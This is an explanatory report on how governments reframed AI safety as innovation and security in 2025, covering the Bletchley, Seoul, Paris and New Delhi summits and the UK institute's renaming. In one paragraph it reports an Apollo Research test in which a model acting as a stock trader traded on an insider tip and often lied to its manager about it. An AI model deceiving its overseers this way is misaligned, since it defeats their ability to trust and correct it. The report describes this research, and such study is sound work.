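# How AI safety was recast as innovation and security in 2025, and what governments then assessed

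## Who assessed AI risks for governments before 2025

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and tells its government what risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Their staff mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Commissioned assessment is a broader term that covers any study or test of AI risks that a government orders, funds or includes in a public body's remit, the official statement of what the body should and should not work on.

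In 2025 governments began to talk less about AI safety and more about action, innovation and security, and they removed "safety" from the names of both institutes. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The Independent's headline, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, suggests instead that the priorities had changed. Which account is closer to the truth depends on what the institutes did under their old names.

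### Bletchley and Seoul

Both institutes date from the week of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement there. The statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), discusses risk in two places. One covers bias, fairness and privacy in AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, where the signatories welcomed efforts in "existing fora". The other covers deliberate misuse of frontier models and "unintended issues of control", with cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and adds that these models might amplify disinformation. The signatories called bias critically important, but their plan for joint work is about frontier models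 and mostly leaves bias to others.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They backed joint testing of the next generation of models, before and after release, for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that they did not settle which models would be tested, or when. Civil society groups at the summit wanted governments to give priority instead to regulating "well established harms" to people's rights and daily lives.

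The British government also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, limited the writers to synthesising existing research, without making policy recommendations. The institute would house the secretariat. The commissioned report became the International AI Safety Report.

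Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU met at the AI Seoul Summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they aimed to build an international network around their publicly backed institutes. Members might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and make their testing methods compatible. By then, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had a safety unit inside its new AI Office. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported that the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with more than $11 million committed to research. The network was based on statements of intent, so each government could still decide what its own institute would examine.

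### Three kinds of risk

The British government set the widest aim. In a press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised that the institute would study the whole range of dangers, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the one it called least likely but most extreme, people losing control of AI altogether. The institute's founding paper listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that help malicious actors, effects on society, loss of control, and the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their systems. The first three are kinds of harm, and the institute described an early example of each in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

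Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud. The institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether a language model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The firm's experts broke an attack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored the model on each against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores came from expert judgement, and nobody compared them with what novices could do unaided, so the study provides little evidence of how much the model added. A second result showed the trend more clearly, with language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rising from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

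Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human oversight in ways people cannot readily stop. The institute relied on outside partners to study this risk. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, set up a language model as a stock trader for a fictional company, told it that insider trading is illegal, put it under pressure to perform and then had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and when its manager asked about the tip, it frequently lied. The institute warned that a single demonstration in a toy simulation cannot show how likely such behaviour is in real use. Deceiving an overseer is one ingredient of loss of control, but the demonstration falls well short of a system that people cannot stop.

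Societal harms include discrimination, misinformation, job loss and environmental damage. To test for bias, the institute's own researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing a friend, recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but 13% of the time if they were less affluent, when it usually suggested becoming a historian. The researchers chose careers because the harm from biased advice can be measured in lost earnings, a measure many earlier tests of bias lacked.

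These categories overlap. A disinformation campaign is misuse by whoever runs it, and it becomes a societal harm once people stop trusting what they read. The founding paper listed "large-scale disinformation campaigns" under malicious use and "impacts on democracy" under societal effects. A government can therefore stop studying misinformation as a social problem and still study it as a hostile act.

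In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as understanding and preventing any harm from AI, including psychological, social and economic harm. AI security meant only protecting AI systems themselves from attack or theft. The government's work covered both. Under those definitions, a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon was a safety problem. By 2025 ministers were calling the same danger a security problem, so the change in vocabulary was partly a relabelling of existing work.

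### The American institute and national security

Within days of President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, the Department of Commerce said it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and, in broader terms, provide places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

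The U.S. AI Safety Institute's own guidance was much narrower. In July 2024 it published a draft for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health. The institute asked developers to list who might misuse a model and for what, decide in advance what level of risk they will not accept, and measure the risk before release. The draft covers dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. It expressly excludes "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (a model's confident false statements). The institute called these risks important and referred developers to other federal documents, including NIST's general framework for managing AI risk.

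This repeated the Bletchley division, which was in place in Washington half a year before the change of administration. Loss of control also got little attention in the draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, welcomed the guidance in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but noted that developers would still need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The US AI Safety Institute's second draft, of 15 January 2025, still covered only misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists two long appendices among the additions, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cybersecurity.

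The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on 24 October, formally required the institute to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and gave it 180 days to do so. Testers were to find out whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The last two cover part of what others call loss of control. Agencies with the necessary secrets would do the classified testing, with the National Security Agency covering cyber threats and the Department of Energy covering nuclear and radiological ones.

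Biden's memorandum also covered bias. Voluntary testing was to address risks to civil rights, privacy and freedom of expression, including discrimination, "as appropriate", but with no deadline. Guidance on "societal risks" did have a deadline, but the example given was again misuse, with people using models to harass or impersonate others.

On 20 November 2024 the institute formed a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to organise the security work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten of Energy's national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. They would run joint risk assessments covering nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list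 includes no civil rights or consumer protection agency. The American turn to security had therefore begun before the institute was renamed in 2025.

### How a government shapes an assessment

A government has little need to dictate findings when it can first decide the assessors' remit, their money and staff, their access to models, and whether to publish. These decisions are a better guide to a change of policy than the assessing body's name, because each leaves evidence that outsiders can compare from year to year.

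The UK AI Safety Institute's work began to narrow within three months of its launch, under the same government that had promised a broad remit. In November 2023, the British list of misuse topics included persuasion and disinformation. By February 2024, the institute had cut its misuse work to two streams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyberattacks. It kept societal impacts, but described them as the effects on people of interacting with AI and the kinds of task they use it for. After the career-advice study, the team planned to concentrate on psychological effects and effects on what people believe. The institute said it would build capacity for other risks in time.

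How much of its remit a body can carry out depends on its money and staff. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started with £100 million, and ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the need continued. They also gave the institute priority access to public supercomputers. In the *third progress report*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, counted 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024). He also announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts, which suggests the institute took that part of its remit seriously. Staffing also affects which questions a body can assess. The institute chose its first topics partly by where it had expertise or could borrow some, and a task force drawn from weapons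 laboratories and defence agencies will be better at some questions than at others.

Both institutes depended on companies for access to unreleased models, because neither was a regulator or could force developers to hand them over. On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Even Biden's order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". Voluntary access could work, and MeriTalk reported that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024. Early access matters most for dangers that a government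 wants to catch before release. For societal harms, the British institute's founding paper also foresaw a need for data on how people use a system after release and reports of what goes wrong.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a risk missing from the public record was never tested or was tested without the results being published. The UK AI Safety Institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and it planned to release only a selection of results. Its first published results on frontier models, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. They did not cover societal impacts, although the institute had a team for them. In the United States, Biden asked for a report on the US institute's test findings at least once a year, but named only the President and other agencies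 as its readers.

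## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless mitigated, and they hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. In *Leaked*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared a draft of the French summit's statement with that commitment and found no thresholds and no plan for setting them later. The draft did include plans to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs.

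### France's agenda

France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. In CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Caroli writes that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity rather than risk management. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries. The larger attendance helped France attract investment but made agreement harder.

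More than 700 people prepared the summit in five working groups, according to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The groups covered innovation and culture, the future of work, "trusted AI", AI in the public interest, and global governance. The organisers wanted to spread access to AI beyond a few companies and to cut its energy use, which they called untenable. They cited a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. They also wanted more countries to help govern AI, since by their count seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives and 119 took part in none.

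The investment announcements got most of the attention. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, a group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission added the other €50 billion.

Safety belonged to the "trusted AI" group. The organisers reasoned that the Bletchley summit had already started the scientific work of finding out what researchers agree on, so Paris should move on to technical tools and common standards. They promised work on AI and cybersecurity, manipulated information, discrimination and "serious risks" from malicious use, as well as a review of companies' existing safety commitments. The list did not include loss of control. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy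 for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

The main stage featured less discussion of AI safety than the brochure suggested. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that participants had to present emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. CSIS noted that many of the companies that had made commitments in Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety framework at the event, and they used the stage to show new products. The programme included a half-day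 exercise for 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts to rehearse cyber crises involving AI. Such an exercise helps prepare for one kind of misuse but doesn't measure what a given model can do.

### The statement, clause by clause

The countries that signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* in Paris had little chance to change it there. The EU's member states had approved it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final text identical to the 30 January draft the newsletter had leaked.

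The full text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six clauses. The first, an introduction, describes AI as "a major paradigm shift" and sets out three principles: science, solutions (with an emphasis on open models) and policy standards. In the second, the signatories call for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity.

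The third clause is the longest and holds nearly all the promised work. It opens with a list of existing initiatives, from UN resolutions to the G7's Hiroshima process, and continues with six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability
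- international cooperation

The summit's statement lists six priorities, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in one of them. The statement then introduces a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

In the fourth clause, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" that covers safety, sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also recommit to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both planned in the UN's Global Digital Compact.

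Only the fifth clause is about safety. It opens with the idea that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The sixth clause lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and a forum on AI ethics in Thailand.

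The statement addresses severe risks only by praising earlier meetings. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, all of which governments had discussed at Bletchley. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published shortly before the summit. The UN scientific panel in the fourth clause is a separate body from Bengio's team.

### What Paris commissioned

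Most of the assessment work is in initiatives that France and its partners announced alongside the summit statement. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes the environmental initiatives. The summit's governance group described its project in Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The table below combines these with the plans in the summit statement and the press kit.

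| Initiative | Who was behind it | Purpose | Stage in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory on energy and AI | International Energy Agency | Collect data on the energy needs of data centres and models, and on uses of AI in the energy system | Starting |
| Network of observatories on work | Existing national, international and private bodies | Share knowledge of AI's effects on jobs, training and working conditions | In preparation |
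| Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | Nine founding countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya | Support shared data, open tools, audits, computing and skills | Starting |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | United Nations | Scientific advice and talks on governance | Endorsement of an existing plan |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Coordinate work on AI's environmental effects | Starting, with 91 partners |
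| Position paper on AI and the environment | The research institute Inria and the French ecology ministry | Identify what stands in the way of limiting the damage | Already out |
| Roadmap for environmental standards | More than 30 public and private partners | Guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact | Already out |
| Working group on sustainable AI | ITU | Measure the footprint of different AI workloads | Under way |
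| Guide to generative AI for environmental knowledge | UN agencies, the OECD, Inria and others | Advice on giving people access to environmental documents | In preparation |
| Work on information integrity | The summit's "trusted AI" group | Assess AI's real impact on the reliability of information | Promise in the press kit |
| Map of AI governance | 29 states, with international bodies, companies and civil society groups | Show where rules exist or are missing | Seven months of work complete |

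The energy observatory has the clearest remit. An established agency would collect and analyse data by a transparent method so that governments could anticipate how much power data centres will need. The observatory would also promote AI as a way of making energy systems more efficient. Members of the jobs network are likewise meant both to anticipate AI's effects on workplaces and to "use AI to foster productivity". These tasks are compatible, but a body that both studies a technology's effects and encourages its use has a reason to prefer favourable findings.

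Companies played a large part in the environmental work. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's 91 partners included 37 technology companies, among them the chipmaker Nvidia and several data centre operators. According to the coalition's presentation, members could choose which projects to back. Researchers might therefore get figures that only companies hold, but they had no power to demand them.

Two of the studies, the position paper and the standards roadmap, were available by the time of the summit. The ITU group planned a final report before COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025, and the UN Environment Programme planned to release a guide in March 2025 on buying energy-efficient data centres. The statement set no deadline for the work on jobs.

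No entry in the table is a programme to test frontier models. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained to Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or "government testing of AI systems". At about the same time, China announced a new body, which Ó hÉigeartaigh described as an association with several testing and evaluation hubs in Beijing and Shanghai. CSIS called it China's answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American ones.

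### A wider list with a gap in it

The Paris summit narrowed the range of frontier-model risks that governments wanted to understand. Its statement omits the dangers that Bletchley's signatories had chosen for joint work. The list of social questions, however, grew longer. The Paris signatories described energy as a new topic for the summits, and their statement also included labour markets, market concentration, intellectual property and linguistic diversity.

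The Paris statement also dropped some of the Bletchley declaration's language on social issues. It omits the words "bias", "fairness" and "privacy" and uses broader terms such as "human rights" and "gender equality" instead. The press kit had promised discussion of discrimination, and the work group on jobs wanted tools to prevent discrimination against women in hiring, but the statement mentions neither. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern is extreme risk, also found discussion of current harms "notably muted" at the summit.

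Mentioning a subject in a statement also commits governments to little. Of all the social subjects, only energy went to an agency that already had a staff and a method. Jobs went to a network that did not exist yet, and linguistic diversity and consumer protection were included in a "global reflection". So although the list of subjects grew, most of the additional assessment commissioned was about energy and the environment.

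Some people thought the new balance was right. In *The Paris AI Summit*, John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green of Oxford University welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats, those that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future, but still called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, went further and hoped that Paris would marginalise existential risk for good. This argument applies to only one part of what Bletchley covered. Governments can take seriously the danger that AI will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without believing that it will end humanity, and the Paris statement leaves out that danger as well.

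### JD Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day, in his first speech abroad in office. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the delegates he would discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then made four points. The administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the one other countries choose. It opposed "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free of "ideological bias" and prevent its use for authoritarian censorship. It would also pursue growth that helps workers.

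Vance aimed his remarks on regulation at Europe. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, for making companies police "so-called misinformation", and the EU's privacy law for the costs it puts on small firms. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, adding that it would take power plants and chip factories. He also said that those who ask for safety rules are often companies that already lead the market, and that governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. That is a fair question, but the answer would not show whether the danger the company warns of is real.

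"Ideological bias" is the administration's term for political slant in AI output. Vance's example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Political slant differs from discrimination against groups of people, such as the career advice that varied with parents' wealth in the British institute's test. A developer could remove all political slant from a model without reducing that discrimination.

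Vance described the dangers of AI as coming mostly from other countries. He said authoritarian governments had used AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and keep adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. On jobs, he said AI "will never replace human beings". The same day, dozens of governments endorsed a network to study how AI would affect employment.

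Vance's speech was less absolute than its best-known lines. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes him as saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He objected to letting them dominate. Von der Leyen spoke next, and Vance did not stay to listen, according to CSIS.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

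The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but a spokesperson objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In a letter to the House of Lords five months later, a minister gave the same two reasons in almost the same words, and added that Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit (Twycross, 2025).

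The complaint about security fits the text, which does not address national security. A note in the version published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Earlier summits had the same limit, according to the note, but governments at Bletchley still discussed biotechnology and cyberattacks. The complaint about governance is harder to assess because the British government did not publish the wording it wanted. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

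Britain's refusal raised the obvious suspicion that it was following Washington. Before the summit, Bradley had told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the Americans did. Downing Street denied following the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain's support for the sustainability agreement is evidence against the suspicion, since the Americans reportedly disliked environmental language. According to PYMNTS, a British government source also cited wording that Britain had been unable to amend, which is plausible because the text barely changed after January. Britain may well have wanted both to stay close to Washington and to protect its own security interests. The security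 motive is at least consistent with its decision three days later to put "security" into the name of its own institute.

The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reported that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the Americans had also stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final statement has much about the environment and the UN but nothing about existential risk. That omission is weak evidence of American influence, because existential risk was already absent from the draft of 30 January and the French organisers had their own reasons for leaving it out.

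Britain refused to sign the summit declaration because it wanted more about security threats, whereas the United States apparently refused because it wanted less about nearly every other subject.

### How many signed

News reports gave at least five different totals for the signatories of the summit statement. The Canadian list names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 in all. The BBC's "60 countries" thus counts two organisations as countries. Digital Watch's list has 73 lines. It prints Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries, the figure that Tasioulas and colleagues give. It also includes 15 organisations, among them the UN, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and two French research institutions. Counting Estonia twice would give the "58 countries and 15 institutions" in South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign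 Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025).

The best figure for the number of countries that signed the Paris declaration is 58, counting the Vatican but not the EU. China and India were among them. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives both 60 and 64. The lists of signatories do not explain these higher numbers. Late additions might, because the French presidency said that more countries could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

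### The critics and the organisers' answer

Bengio, whose report had ended up in the back room, wrote that AI poses major risks soon enough that leaders need to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the statement's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign.

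Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement to Euronews (2025), he said it had neglected three subjects: the risks of AI, economic upheaval, and the need for democracies to stay ahead. Vance's question about motives applies to Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, but it has much less force against Bengio and Russell, academics who made the same complaint.

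Other critics objected to the influence of industry. Euronews compared the event to a tech fair. Transformer complained that Macron had turned it into a showcase for French companies, above all Mistral, a language-model developer that a former French digital minister had helped to found. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that investigates automated decision-making, regretted that the summit had not challenged the "bigger-is-better" thinking of large technology companies. It wanted smaller systems for specific social problems instead of general-purpose models that a handful of companies control. The safety critics also disliked the prominence of these companies at the summit, but they wanted governments to examine the biggest models more closely, while AlgorithmWatch doubted that anyone should rely on such models at all.

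The organisers had answered much of this in advance. Bouverot presented the summit as unusually inclusive, with 800 companies and civil society organisations consulted, and as a chance to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". The organisers promised in the press kit that "no subject will be avoided". Macron disagreed with Vance about regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, was confident that the important conversations about safety were happening in Paris even if the official outcome did not reflect them. CSIS's account of lively side events on frontier risk, including loss of control, partly supports this.

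The defence is more convincing on breadth than on safety. France involved far more countries than Britain had and put the environment on the agenda, backed by projects. But the organisers had planned to build solutions and standards on the scientific work begun at Bletchley, and the first full report from that work was ready in time for the summit. They could have presented it on the main stage without dropping any of their other subjects.

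### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit a year later and changed the name again, to the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series held in the global South, and it closed with $200 billion in investment pledges, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an account of a later summit, describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Most of that shift had already happened at the Paris summit.

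The New Delhi declaration keeps the Paris framing. In its preamble, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces, the participants write that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Greater Kashmir (2026) lists the seven pillars:

- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
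- access for social empowerment
- human capital
- resilient, efficient and innovative systems

One of the seven is about making AI trustworthy, much as one of the six priorities was in Paris. The Paris signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". The signatories of the later declaration similarly called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). In that sentence, at least, "secure" replaces "safety". Daily Sabah reported that the declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities across countries.

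The United States and Britain, which had not signed in Paris, signed this time, along with China, France, Russia and many others, according to NewsX (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) confirms that every G7 member signed. The first official total, on 21 February, was 88 signatories, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, so later reports mention 89 countries.

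Washington refused to sign the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration. Neither imposed binding duties, so differences in content are more likely to explain the change. The New Delhi declaration strongly emphasizes national sovereignty, according to NewsX. The environment was a separate priority in Paris, but the New Delhi pillars include it only as efficiency. These changes would have removed some of the reported American objections. They would have done little to meet Britain's request for harder answers on national security, but Britain signed anyway.

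## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department published the speech that day with a press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle issued a written statement (the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025) and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The four documents share much of their wording but differ on bias and loss of control, the two most disputed subjects.

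### A longer list of crimes

According to the press release, the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyberattacks had been the institute's two misuse topics since early 2024. Fraud and child sexual abuse had not been named as priorities before, although the UK government had included "cyber-criminality" in the institute's founding paper.

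The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to work on these crimes. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government had said earlier that month that it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for making such images. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of this material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove it, had quadrupled in a year. He also described a video call in which criminals used deepfakes, AI imitations of real people, to pose as bank officials and steal $25 million.

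Kyle relied on the institute's tests for his claims about weapons and cyberattacks. He said that in 2024 models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried. Making a weapon takes much more than answering exam questions, but the results support his claim that the relevant capabilities were rising. The institute would assess these capabilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre for work on cyberattacks.

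In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open model. The founding paper had already put open models in scope, so the instruction added little to the remit, but it may have had more effect on publication. Kyle told the Munich audience that Britain could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with its allies. A year earlier the institute had planned to publish a selection of its findings.

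### "Won't change", and no focus on bias

In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but his department also announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already stopped working on bias. Ian Hogarth, still its chair, suggested that it had never really worked on bias when he said, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

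The founding documents contradict him. In them, the government included bias in the remit of the UK AI Safety Institute, suggested that it develop ways to check training data for bias, and wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope". Staff then did some of this work, testing career advice and repeating a 2023 study of stereotypes in image generators with newer and more varied models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced people with mostly non-white faces. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services.

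A more modest version of the government's claim is better supported. By February 2024 the institute planned to concentrate on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs, so it may have had little bias testing left to stop a year later. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government had also left bias to existing international and domestic processes, but it still included bias in the new institute's remit.

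The claim that the institute's work "won't change" is also hard to reconcile with the new team, because investigating child abuse images with the Home Office is new work for the institute, whatever it does about bias.

| Document | Bias and free speech | Continuity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | The work "won't change" | Not mentioned |
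| Kyle's Munich speech, 14 February | Staff are not looking into free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | The change matches what most people would expect of the institute | It "would be catastrophic" |
| Written statement to UK Parliament, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them, and the department deals with them elsewhere | The name reflects long-standing priorities | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
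| Kyle's letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" them, and the department deals with them elsewhere | The change matches public expectations | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

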